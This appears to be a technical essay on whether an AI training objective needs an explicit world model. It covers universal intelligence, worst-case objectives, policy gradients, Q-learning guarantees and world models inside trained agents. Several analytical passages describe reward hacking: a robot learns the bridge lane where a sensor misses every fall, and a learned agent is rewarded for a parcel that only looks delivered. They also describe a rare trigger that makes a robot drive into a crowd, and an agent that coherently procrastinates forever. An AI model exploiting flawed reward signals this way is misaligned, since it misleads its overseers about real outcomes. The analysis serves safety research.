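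Economists study a similar case, in which a manager's effort changes the chance of a profit. Baccelli argues that if the probabilities depend on the act, the utilities may depend on it too, because effort is unpleasant. The two kinds of dependence can cancel out, so that the manager behaves exactly as Savage's theory predicts. Similarly, the traveller's scores would fit a fixed model if U′ could depend on the policy. But U′ would then be close to an arbitrary function on policies rather than a utility function on trajectories, and whoever wrote it down would need to know how Death predicts.

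### Averaging over all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that doesn't single out any environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent with policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward never exceed 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts eight times as much as one that needs 13. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

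Υ is a definite function from policies to real numbers, and defining it doesn't require describing the depot or the bridge. But it was never meant to specify what anyone should want. In this formalism, the environment produces the rewards along with the observations, so each environment comes with its own goal. A delivery robot that is perfect at its own depot and useless everywhere else would score very low, as Legg and Hutter say the chess computer Deep Blue would.

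Legg and Hutter also give an example showing that doing well on this kind of average doesn't guarantee doing well in a particular environment. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time. The player gets each note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". Any intelligent player will be saying "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A very dim player might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it does better on average across the environments that fit what the player has seen.

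Υ is uncomputable because Kolmogorov complexity is. That alone does not disqualify it as an objective, since davidad only requires J to be well defined. It is also possible to prove some things about Υ. If someone finds a 10-bit program for an environment, that environment's weight is at least 2^(−10), so a policy's score is at least 2^(−10) times the reward it earns there. No algorithm can produce upper bounds that converge to the score as well, because Υ would then be computable, and lower bounds alone cannot show that a policy is close to the best.

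Averaging a policy's scores over many environments is also equivalent to using one world model, because the weighted average equals the policy's score in a single environment that mixes them. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this fact in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose the owner gives equal weight to a 10% and a 12% chance of a fall. The bridge scores 4 at 10% and 2.8 at 12%, which average to 3.4. A single model with an 11% chance of a fall gives the same score, 10 − 60 × 0.11 = 3.4. Over several trips, the chance of a fall in the mixed environment depends on what happened on earlier trips. A fall on the first trip is evidence for the 12% figure, so it raises the chance of a fall on the second from 11% to about 11.1%. Υ works in the same way with infinitely many environments, so adopting it means adopting one very broad world model.

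That model depends on the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) that we use to measure program length. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because a translating program lets one machine run programs written for another, so switching adds at most the translator's length to any complexity K. But adding a constant to K multiplies the weights by a constant factor, which can be about a million for a 20-bit translator.

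Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of universal machine can drastically change which policy is best. They pick any computable policy, such as "always take the road", and construct an environment that behaves like the original mixture until the agent deviates from the policy, after which the reward is always 0. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, and show that some universal machine produces the combined mixture. An agent that stays on the road never gets evidence against the constructed environment. If it leaves the road, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.01, the best policy stays on the road as long as the expected reward there is more than 0.01, even if taking the bridge would yield nearly 1.

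It follows that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some universal machine. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Υ for a given machine, can score close to the minimum when another machine defines the score. Leike and Hutter also construct machines on which every policy gets exactly the same score if only a fixed number of steps counts. Such a machine scrambles the agent's actions so that what the agent sees no longer depends on what it does. If an owner used it to define J, training could not fail to meet the objective, but J would give no basis for preferring one policy to another.

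Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural. But with ε at 0.001, the machine that punishes disobedience needs only about 10 extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. One could insist on machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but someone would have to choose that reference machine. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by studying how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that the distribution he wanted doesn't exist. Dai makes the same complaint about universal distributions, which he says contain information about which machine we used.

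Pareto optimality is a criterion that doesn't require weights over environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this criterion when the class contains all computable environments. If a rival policy ever acts differently, some environment leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the original action and 0 forever after the rival's. Any distinction between good and bad policies must therefore come from the weights.

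*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and mentions that extra exploration can help. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Exploration can give a learner guarantees over a class of environments, but it does not make Υ less dependent on the machine. Exploration is also risky. Leike and Hutter note that one agent with such a guarantee has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

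### Taking the worst case

If the owner knows only that the chance of a fall lies between 5% and 15%, the owner can score each policy by the worst result that this range allows. In general, let C be a credal set, that is, a set of probability distributions that the owner considers possible, and define

J(π) = the minimum over P in C of E[U | π, P]

The bridge's expected utility is 10 − 60p, which falls from 7 when p is 5% to 1 when p is 15%. So the bridge scores 1, the road scores 3 and the road wins. A robot that takes the bridge with probability q scores 3 − 2q, so mixing the two never raises the score here. Under a single model with p at 10%, the middle of the range, the bridge would have won.

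Maxmin expected utility, a rule from economics, chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1989. Baccelli describes it as a rule under which the probabilities depend on the act, because it evaluates each act using the distribution that is worst for that act. People who follow it can violate Savage's axioms. In robust Markov decision processes, the designer specifies a set of possible distributions for each transition instead of a single one. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making that extends the idea to learning. In its simplest form, the agent's hypotheses are sets of distributions, and the agent judges policies by their worst-case expected utility.

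The owner still has to write down the states, the actions and the set, and the ends of the range don't fully define the set. Suppose there are two bridges, and the owner knows that one has a 5% chance of a fall and the other 15%, but not which is which. Always taking the same bridge scores 1 in the worst case, because it may be the one with the 15% chance. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip falls 10% of the time whichever bridge is worse, so it scores 4 and beats the road. If the owner knows only that each bridge has a chance somewhere between 5% and 15%, both may be at 15%, so the coin toss scores only 1 and the road is better. Robust decision processes often use sets like this, with a separate range for each state and action, because they make the best policy much easier to compute. However, these sets leave out anything the owner knows about how the unknown quantities are related.

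In the first case, the coin toss scores higher than either bridge does on its own. No single model with a utility function on trajectories could reproduce these scores, because under one model the coin toss would score halfway between the two bridges. Worst-case objectives therefore include some that expected utility cannot express, even when probabilities are moved into the utility function.

A worst-case objective requires less knowledge than a precise model, but the owner must still rule out some possibilities. To prove that the bridge scores at least 1, the owner only needs to know that p is at most 15%. An owner who knows nothing has to let p be anything from 0 to 1, and perhaps allow for a drop on the road too. The worst case for both routes is then a certain fall, so both score −50 and J is the same for every policy. davidad recommends credal sets for a different reason, as protection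 against errors in the model.

### Referring to the actual world

One alternative is to define J(π) as the expected utility of π in the actual world, without stating a world model. The robot's true chance of falling, p, might be a definite number even if nobody knows it, just as the number of trees in Canada is definite though nobody has counted them. J(bridge) would then be 10 − 60p.

This assumes that such a chance exists. On the first account Dai considers, only one world-history is real, and probabilities describe our beliefs about it. The actual world then contains falls and deliveries but no probability of falling. If the robot made a single trip, J(bridge) would be either 10 or −50. J also has to score policies that nobody will ever run, so the definition only works if there are facts about what would have happened under them, which the actual history doesn't include.

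Even if all these facts exist, the definition supports hardly any proofs. Whatever a proof establishes holds in every environment where its axioms are true. If no axiom describes what "the actual world" refers to, the only provable statements are those true in all environments. Suppose the robot's owner knows which outcomes each route can lead to but not how often they occur. The owner can prove that J(bridge) lies between −50 and 10 and that J(road) is 3, but not that the bridge is better than the road, because in some environments it isn't. In a list of optimality criteria for learning agents, Leike and Hutter note a similar objection, that asking for the best policy in the true environment requires knowing that environment in advance.

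With the axiom that p is below 7/60, the proof takes one line, but that axiom is a small, partial world model because it describes how the environment responds to an action. If the axiom is instead that p lies between 5% and 15%, one can prove only that J(bridge) is between 1 and 7. The environments that satisfy the axioms form a credal set, and no provable lower bound on J can be higher than the worst case over this set. An actual-world objective and a worst-case objective can therefore lead to the same bound. However, the worst-case J ranks the road above the bridge, while the better route under the actual-world J remains unknown until someone learns more about p.

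Experience can support an axiom without replacing it. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge 100 times without falling. If p were 7/60 or more, the chance of this record would be at most (53/60)^100, or about four in a million. But this calculation assumes that the trips are independent and that p never changes. Any conclusion about the next trip also assumes that it will be like the others. None of these assumptions follows from the record.

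### Utilities on events

Every objective so far that uses a utility function has applied it to complete trajectories. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this requires too much. He remains a Bayesian but rejects all three parts of a view he calls reductive utility: that a possible world is more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe, that preferences are a function from worlds to real numbers, and that a computer could calculate that function.

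His alternative is a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed, in which the basic objects are events, such as "the robot falls". Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", but there need not be any complete worlds underneath them. Perhaps one can always add more detail to an event, however specific it already is. Each event has a probability and an expected utility of its own, and these must be consistent with one another. For two events A and B that exclude each other,

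U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The robot's owner can set the utility of a fall on the bridge at −50 without considering what lies below. Later the owner learns that 60% of falls end in the river and 40% on the bank. If landing in the river is worth −60, then landing on the bank has to be worth −35, since 0.6 × (−60) + 0.4 × (−35) = −50. The owner could also decide that −50 was wrong and change it. Under the framework, the utility of a fall must equal the average of the utilities of the two landings, weighted by their probabilities.

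J(π) can then be the expected utility of the event that the robot follows π, which can be defined without describing a complete world. This relaxes davidad's requirement if "world-model" means a description of everything, but the formula still contains probabilities. Starting from only a ranking of events by desirability does not avoid them. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, prove that a ranking that satisfies certain axioms can be represented by a probability and a utility, with the value of each event equal to its conditional expected utility. The ranking therefore already contains information about how likely things are, much as a ranking of Savage's acts does.

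Demski's main example of a preference that reductive utility excludes involves a button that an agent may push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, regardless of the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads a day-by-day record of the world can output 10 as soon as it finds a push. If the agent never pushes the button, the program searches forever, so it cannot compute the utility of that world.

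An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Say it starts with a 1/4 chance of never pushing, and chances of 3/8, 3/16, 3/32 and so on of pushing on the first, second, third and later days. Its expected utility is 10 × 3/4 − 10 × 1/4 = 5. After one day without a push, the chance that it ever pushes drops to 60% and its expected utility to 2. After two days, the chance is about 43% and the expected utility about −1.4. These numbers are easy to compute, and since pushing the button is worth 10, the agent would push it at once.

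A reviewer of Demski's essay doubted both that we need preferences of this kind and that events make them as manageable as the example suggests. The probabilities in the example are unusually convenient. Suppose instead that somebody picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program finishes after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of what happens over any finite stretch of days. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program finishes, which no algorithm can compute. The reviewer agreed with Demski that utilities should not have to refer to the smallest physical details, but thought his proposal only hints at a solution, because it doesn't say what language the agent uses to describe events or how observations change their desirability.

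Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can hold and revise beliefs about mathematical facts. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can easily exploit them by offering it bets. He admits that when waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always coherently expecting to push it eventually. If J were the agent's own expected utility, the agent could score well every day and never do what its designers wanted. Demski says we might strongly object to such a system, and he counts this behavior as an alignment problem. To prove that an agent won't procrastinate forever, its designers would need a J that does not depend on the agent's own expectations, and assumptions about what the agent will actually do.

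## How model-free reinforcement learning optimises an unwritten objective

Most of these alternatives require the owner to write down something that determines a policy's score, but model-free reinforcement learning can improve a policy without it. The owner sends the robot out, records the utility of each trip and adjusts the policy. J tends to rise even though nobody has a formula for it.

### The policy gradient

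Suppose the policy depends on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. One can improve the policy by changing θ in the direction in which J rises fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The following derivation shows why this gradient doesn't require the transition probabilities, here written T, even though J is the sum of P(τ | θ) × U(τ) over all trajectories τ and P(τ | θ) depends on T.

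The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's starting and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(τ | θ) = log P(s_0) + Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ log T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Only the policy's terms contain θ. The starting and transition terms have a derivative of zero, which leaves

∇ log P(τ | θ) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

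The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P = P × ∇ log P. Since U doesn't depend on θ,

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ | θ) × U(τ) = Σ P(τ | θ) × U(τ) × ∇ log P(τ | θ) = E[ U(τ) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The final expression is an average over trajectories that the policy produces. A learner can estimate it by running the policy, multiplying each trajectory's utility by the sum of the policy's derivatives, and averaging the results. The transition probabilities still determine how often each trajectory occurs, but nobody has to specify them, because running the policy in the environment samples trajectories at the right frequencies.

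For the delivery robot, let θ be q, the probability of taking the bridge. The derivative of log q is 1/q, and the derivative of log(1 − q) is −1/(1 − q). At q = 0.5, a fast delivery contributes 10 × 2 = 20, a fall contributes −50 × 2 = −100, and a slow delivery contributes 3 × (−2) = −6. If the chance of a fall on the bridge is 10%, these outcomes make up 45%, 5% and 50% of trips, so the average contribution is 9 − 5 − 3 = 1, which is the slope of J(q) = 3 + q.

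Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this kind for networks whose units choose their outputs at random. For episodes of several steps, he imagined one copy of the network for each step instead of splitting up the probability of a trajectory. His REINFORCE algorithms change each weight by α(r − b)e, where α is a learning rate, r is the reward, and e is the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen output. The baseline b is often an average of recent rewards. It doesn't alter the expected change, because e averages to zero, but Williams reports that a good baseline can make learning much faster. With a baseline of 3.5, the robot's three contributions become 13, −107 and 1, but still average 1.

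The learner is optimising expected reward, which Williams calls a "well-defined, deterministic function" of the weights, though the learner has no access to the function itself. This requires the environment to draw inputs and rewards from fixed distributions, and each trial's input to be independent of the others. Under these conditions, model-free learning has a definite J, the actual-world objective. The environment supplies samples that are enough for the learner to increase J, but a proof about J has to start from axioms.

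Following the gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Williams expected his algorithms to usually reach a local maximum, where no small change helps, but he had no proof that they converge. In one of the simplest cases, the learner always ends up choosing a single action, which may be the wrong one. For example, we can rescale the robot's utilities so that a fall is worth 0, a fast delivery 1 and a slow one 53/60. With a baseline of 0, every slow delivery then makes the road more likely, although the bridge is slightly better on average. A robot that starts at q = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5 has about a 25% chance of never trying the bridge.

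### Two definitions of "model-free"

Researchers have found it hard to say exactly which learners are model-free. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) observe that model-based algorithms generally retain information about transitions, while model-free ones keep only value estimates. They define a model-free algorithm by its memory use rather than formalising this intuition. Its memory use must grow more slowly than S²A, the number of entries in a full table of transition probabilities for S states and A actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that table has 10 million entries, whereas a table of values for each state and action has 10,000.

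The definition is precise, but it can misclassify algorithms. In a deterministic environment, a list of the next state for each state and action is a complete model with only S × A entries. A learner that stored this list and planned with it would count as model-free. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that the definition is also of little help with neural networks.

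Sun and colleagues define model-free algorithms by the information they receive. Their definition uses a collection G of functions, such as candidate value functions or policies, each of which assigns a number to every state and action. An algorithm is model-free if it has access to a state only through the numbers that the functions in G assign to it. For example, if every function in G gives the same numbers for an icy depot as for a dry one, a model-free robot cannot tell them apart, even if the difference would help it work out how the bridge behaves. When G contains every possible function, as it does for a learner with a full table, the numbers identify the state, so the definition does not exclude any algorithm.

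With this definition, Sun and colleagues prove that losing information about the state can greatly increase the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy. They construct a family of at most 2^H environments, each with episodes of H steps and a total reward of at most 1. A model-based algorithm that knows the family can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in H. A model-free algorithm that knows only the optimal value functions and policies of these environments needs on the order of 2^H episodes, which is about a trillion for H = 40. With substantially fewer, it has at least a one in three chance of ending up more than 0.5 below the best score in at least one of the environments. This gap exists even though the environments contain no randomness and each part of the state depends on only one part of the previous state.

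The comparison depends on what each algorithm is given. The model-based algorithm needs a family of models that contains the true environment, which can be a much stronger assumption than a collection that contains the optimal value function. A richer G may also reveal the state and let a model-free algorithm avoid the lower bound.

Both definitions describe the learner and don't specify what anyone has written down about the objective. In the second claim, davidad infers a restriction on the learner from a requirement on the objective, but a model-free robot can train on an objective written out in full.

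### Testing one policy

Some guarantees need no transition probabilities. Suppose the owner fixes a policy, runs it for n independent episodes with returns between 0 and 1, and averages the returns. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a misleading average:

P(|average − J(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For an accuracy of 0.01 with 99% confidence, n has to be ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500. The inequality holds for every distribution of returns in this range, so n does not depend on how many trajectories are possible in the environment.

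The robot's utilities run from −50 to 10, so 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.6 on the owner's scale. If 26,500 trips over the bridge average about 4, the owner can be 99% confident that J(bridge) is above 3.4 and that the bridge beats the road. Nobody has to state the chance of a fall, but the test causes about 2,650 falls.

The owner must also fix the policy before collecting the data. Someone who tests a million policies and picks the one with the highest average is likely to pick a lucky one. Being 99% confident that all million averages are accurate to within 0.01 requires about 95,600 episodes per policy. Choosing a policy first and then testing it on new episodes takes less data.

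The range of utilities matters even more, because the number of episodes grows with the square of that range. If a fall might kill a pedestrian and the owner gives that outcome a utility of −50,000, an accuracy of 0.6 takes about 18 billion trips. Limits on how often such accidents happen would reduce this number, but they would be facts about the environment.

### Learning with a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy that the owner already has. Regret bounds also cover the search for a good one. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, prove such a bound for Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. Their version also keeps separate estimates for each step of the episode. After every action, it updates the estimate for the state x and action a that it has just tried:

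Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, a) + α × [r + V(x′) + b]

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and V(x′) is the highest estimate in that state, capped at H. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so H is the largest total reward possible in an episode of H steps. After t visits, the learning rate α is (H + 1)/(H + t), so recent experience counts for more. The bonus b shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

All estimates start at H, so an untried action looks as good as possible. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tries a poor action only until experience has lowered that action's estimate below another's.

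Without this optimism, Q-learning can be very slow. Jin and colleagues describe a "combination lock" in which the agent earns a reward only if it makes the right choice at every step in the first half of the episode. With two actions and 40 steps, a learner whose estimates all start at zero learns nothing until it happens to get the first 20 choices right, which takes about a million episodes on average if it chooses at random.

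For the optimistic version, with probability at least 1 − p, the total regret over T steps is at most a constant times

√(H⁴ × S × A × T × log(SAT/p))

A more complicated bonus reduces the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √H. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(H²SAT), so Q-learning comes fairly close to the limit. It also stores only S × A × H estimates and a few counters, whereas the model-based algorithms in the comparison store transition tables.

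The bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The owner can get a single policy by picking one at random from those the learner used. Its expected shortfall equals the average regret, and the chance that its shortfall is more than three times the average regret is at most one in three. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) does this calculation for a variant of the algorithm and finds that about H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a billion episodes.

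Strehl and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for Delayed Q-learning, which they describe as the first for a model-free algorithm. The algorithm collects a batch of experiences before changing an estimate, and makes the change only if the estimate falls by at least a fixed amount, ε₁. Estimates start at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and never become negative. Each one can therefore change at most 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) times, which is 1,000 times if γ is 0.9 and ε₁ is 0.01. They use this limit to bound the total number of steps on which the learner's policy is more than ε below the best, but they don't bound when those steps occur.

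The proof by Strehl and colleagues refers to transition probabilities. It considers the set of states and actions whose estimates roughly agree with the true transitions and rewards, and they remark that the learner cannot know which states and actions are in this set. The theorem holds whatever the transition probabilities are.

### Whether a class of environments is a world model

davidad includes regret bounds among his three ways to get a guarantee, so they are a fair test of his first claim. The theorem by Jin and colleagues covers every environment in a class. For each environment, J is a definite function on policies. The owner can apply the theorem without knowing which environment the robot is in.

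However, defining the class takes a partial description of the world. The environment must have finitely many states, and the robot must be able to tell them apart. The next state may depend only on the current state, the action and the number of steps so far, and the probabilities must stay the same from one episode to the next. These conditions exclude other drivers who gradually learn that a cautious car will always give way. By choosing this class, the owner has in effect adopted a very large credal set.

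So davidad's first claim is true if a set of environments counts as a "well-defined formal world-model", and false if the model has to give specific transition probabilities. He can probably accept the weaker version of the claim, since he recommends credal sets.

For a set this large, the theorem gives only a relative guarantee, that a trained robot does nearly as well as possible. It can't guarantee that the robot rarely falls, because the set includes environments in which every route ends in a fall. To conclude that the robot's performance is good enough, the owner also has to know something about the actual environment, for example that it has at least one safe route.

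Tabular Q-learning is model-free and has a regret bound, so being model-free doesn't rule out a proof. davidad's second claim is more plausible for end-to-end training. Suppose a robot's policy takes a camera image of 100 × 100 black or white pixels as its state, so there are 2^10,000 possible states. The regret bound grows with the number of states, so until the robot has run for more than 2^10,000 steps, the bound is higher than the most regret the robot could possibly have.

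Guarantees for such large state spaces need other assumptions. According to Sun and colleagues, one must assume, in some form, that the learner's class of functions or models contains the right one. For a neural network, this might mean assuming that some setting of its weights gives the optimal value function. That function depends on the transition probabilities, so the assumption is a claim about the environment.

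### Trials that cannot be repeated

Jin and colleagues assume that the learner can always start another episode. A robot that falls then loses at most the rewards of one episode, so it can try everything. The assumption fails if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, because there would be no later episodes to average the loss over.

Strehl and colleagues do not use restarts, since their learner has a single continuous stream of experience. They compare its policy with the best policy from its current state. Suppose a robot falls into a river on its first day, and nothing it does there ever earns a reward. Every policy is then equally good from that state, so the robot counts as optimal from then on and the guarantee holds, even though the robot is still in the river.

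davidad mentions a related problem in a footnote about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. A learner with one extremely long trajectory has to hope that the world is approximately ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough run shows every kind of situation in its proper proportion. davidad says that it isn't.

Even when trials can be repeated, a run without failures is limited evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries without a failure. A robot with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the owner can rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million deliveries would include about 3,000 failures. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the owner would need to see about three million deliveries without a failure.

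A rare trigger is just as hard to find. If a combination of weather and traffic that occurs on one trip in 10 million makes the robot drive into a crowd, a test of 26,500 trips has less than a 0.3% chance of including it. An adversary who learns about the trigger could also make it common. The test would still have been accurate for the old distribution of trips, but no number of trips from that distribution can show what the robot will do under a different one.

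A world model can help with both problems. If the owner knows how the robot responds to each kind of weather and traffic, an analyst can examine the dangerous combination directly, however rare it is. The analyst then relies on the model being right about situations that few or no people have observed.

### Simulators and the physical world

Suppose the owner trains the robot in a simulator, where one line of code draws a random number between 0 and 1 and drops the robot off the bridge if the number is below 0.1. The learner can be model-free and have no access to that line. J is still formal, and anyone who has the code can prove that J(bridge) is 4. The code is an explicit world model, although its author may have thought of it only as a place to train the robot.

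The same is true of much of the reinforcement learning that has worked best. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) lists Go, competition mathematics and competitive programming as areas where training in low-cost environments has produced superhuman agents. In Go, the rules determine the next position after every move, and in self-play the opponent is also a program. For a programming task in a closed sandbox, the states are the contents of the computer's memory and the transitions are the computer's operations. J is only partly formal if the agent can reach files or people outside the sandbox.

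Taken literally, davidad's second claim is wrong about training in simulators, because a developer can train a policy with a model-free algorithm and then check it against the simulator's code. davidad was probably thinking of a set-up where only a stream of rewards is available. His claim fits that case much better, because there is nothing to check the policy against.

A formal J may still be far too hard to compute, but a simulator also makes sampling easier. Its owner can run 26,500 episodes overnight without damaging a robot. Some simulators let the learner try any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Jin and colleagues note that exploration is then no longer a problem, since trying every action in every state equally often already leads to the most efficient algorithm. They prove their own bound without assuming such a simulator.

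When an agent trains in the physical world, no code defines the transitions, and samples may be slow to collect. Yang notes that training a machine learning model can take days and that testing a scientific result can take months. At one episode a day, 26,500 episodes would take about 73 years.

Slow episodes also interfere with the policy gradient. The learner may update the policy many times while an episode is running, so the result describes an old policy. The learner can correct for this by weighting each trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, as they do in the gradient, so the correction doesn't require a world model either. But Yang notes that the ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates. If each of 100 updates makes an action 5% more likely, a trajectory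 that contains it once gets a weight of about 130, and a few such trajectories can dominate the estimate.

Yang therefore proposes to train agents mostly inside a world model, learned from real data, that predicts how the environment responds, what reward follows and which tasks are likely to come up. Once the model's weights are fixed, an agent's expected score in it is a definite function on policies, even if the agent learns by a model-free method. Real trials then serve mainly to correct the model and test the agent. A proof about the score in the model applies to the physical robot only to the extent that the model is accurate.

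### Received reward and the state of the world

So far, the robot's reward has always equalled the owner's utility. In practice, a learner receives a number that may differ from that utility. Williams defines the objective as the expected value of this number, and his derivation holds whether or not the number reflects what happened.

Suppose the chance of a fall is 15%, so that the bridge is worth 10 − 60 × 0.15 = 1 and the road is better at 3. A tilt sensor reports falls, but it misses half of them and records a slow delivery instead. The average reward for the bridge is then

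0.85 × 10 + 0.075 × (−50) + 0.075 × 3 = 4.975

The learner settles on the bridge. More data doesn't help, because 26,500 trips would only confirm that the average reward is close to 4.975. A regret bound would also be correct, since it compares policies by the rewards the learner receives.

In a simulator, the reward can depend directly on a variable in the code that records whether the robot has fallen. The physical world has no such variable, so rewards have to come from sensors or people's judgements. Rewards can depend on observations in learned world models too. Yang defines the agent's goal using a reward that depends on the final state of the environment, but in the learned version the reward depends on the sequence of observations. In robotics, these observations may be a generated video that another network rates. If a parcel looks delivered in the video, the agent may receive the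 reward even if the parcel has landed behind the fence.

To prove something about falls, and not only about sensor readings, the owner needs a premise that connects the two, for example that the sensor misses at most 1% of falls. This premise describes how part of the environment behaves, so it belongs in a world model. It must also hold under the trained policy, which may differ from the policies under which the owner tested the sensor.

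Suppose the bridge has two lanes, each with a 15% chance of a fall. The sensor misses half of the falls in the left lane and all of them in the right lane, where a metal railing blocks the signal. An owner who tests both lanes equally finds that the sensor misses 75% of falls. The robot earns an average reward of 4.975 in the left lane and 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 3 = 8.95 in the right lane. Training therefore moves the robot into the right lane, where the sensor misses every fall.

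## World models inside trained agents

A robot that learns without a world model may still pick up enough information about its environment that its owner could extract a model from the trained robot instead of writing one. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that this is possible for agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and see its first action can estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

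The theorem assumes finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other. A basic goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal may combine several basic goals in a fixed order and may include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

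The agent's policy takes the goal as an input and never randomises. The agent has a failure rate of δ at depth n if its chance of achieving every goal up to that depth is, for each goal, at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 90% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

### What either-or goals reveal

Let the delivery robot be an agent of this kind, and let a crew lift it back to the depot after every fall. The owner offers it two ways to succeed. It can flash its left light and then cross the bridge 20 times with at most k falls, or flash its right light and cross 20 times with more than k falls. The robot cannot influence how often it falls, so all it can do is announce the likelier alternative. With a 10% chance of a fall on each crossing, the probabilities are:

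| k | At most k falls | More than k falls | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | right light |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | right light |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | left light |

An optimal robot switches to the left light at k = 2. It would do the same for any chance of a fall, p, between about 8% and 13%, so the owner learns that p lies in this range. The owner prefers the bridge only if p is below 11.7%, so this range is too wide to show which route is better. With 100 crossings, the robot switches at k = 10, which narrows the range to between 9.6% and 10.6% and shows that the bridge is better.

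A robot with a failure rate above zero may pick the less likely alternative if the two probabilities are close. At a failure rate of 40%, it could switch at k = 1, since 39% is more than 0.6 × 61%. The owner would then underestimate p. To recover the whole model, the owner repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

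√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so 50 attempts give a depth of n = 101. For an optimal agent at this depth, the error is at most 0.07 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0045, which is over four times the probability itself. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy gives the same accuracy at a depth of 1,001, provided that it keeps up this success rate there.

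### Agents that reveal little

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is optimal at every goal it has to achieve with its next step. Even this agent's policy places no limit on any single transition probability. The policy shows only which action is best for each set of target states, and the same choices would be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, whatever the probabilities of the next states.

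A robot trained for one purpose can be nearly as uninformative. If the owner somehow knows that the robot's policy is optimal, the owner can infer that p is at most 7/60 if it always takes the bridge, or at least 7/60 if it always takes the road, but nothing else about the bridge. The agents in davidad's plan only have to score well on one function J, so the theorem doesn't apply to them unless scoring well on J requires competence at many different goals.

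Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because anyone who trains a general agent has also trained a world model, even unintentionally. Their conclusion is about what successful training produces, so the training algorithm itself can still be model-free.

### An experiment with 20 states

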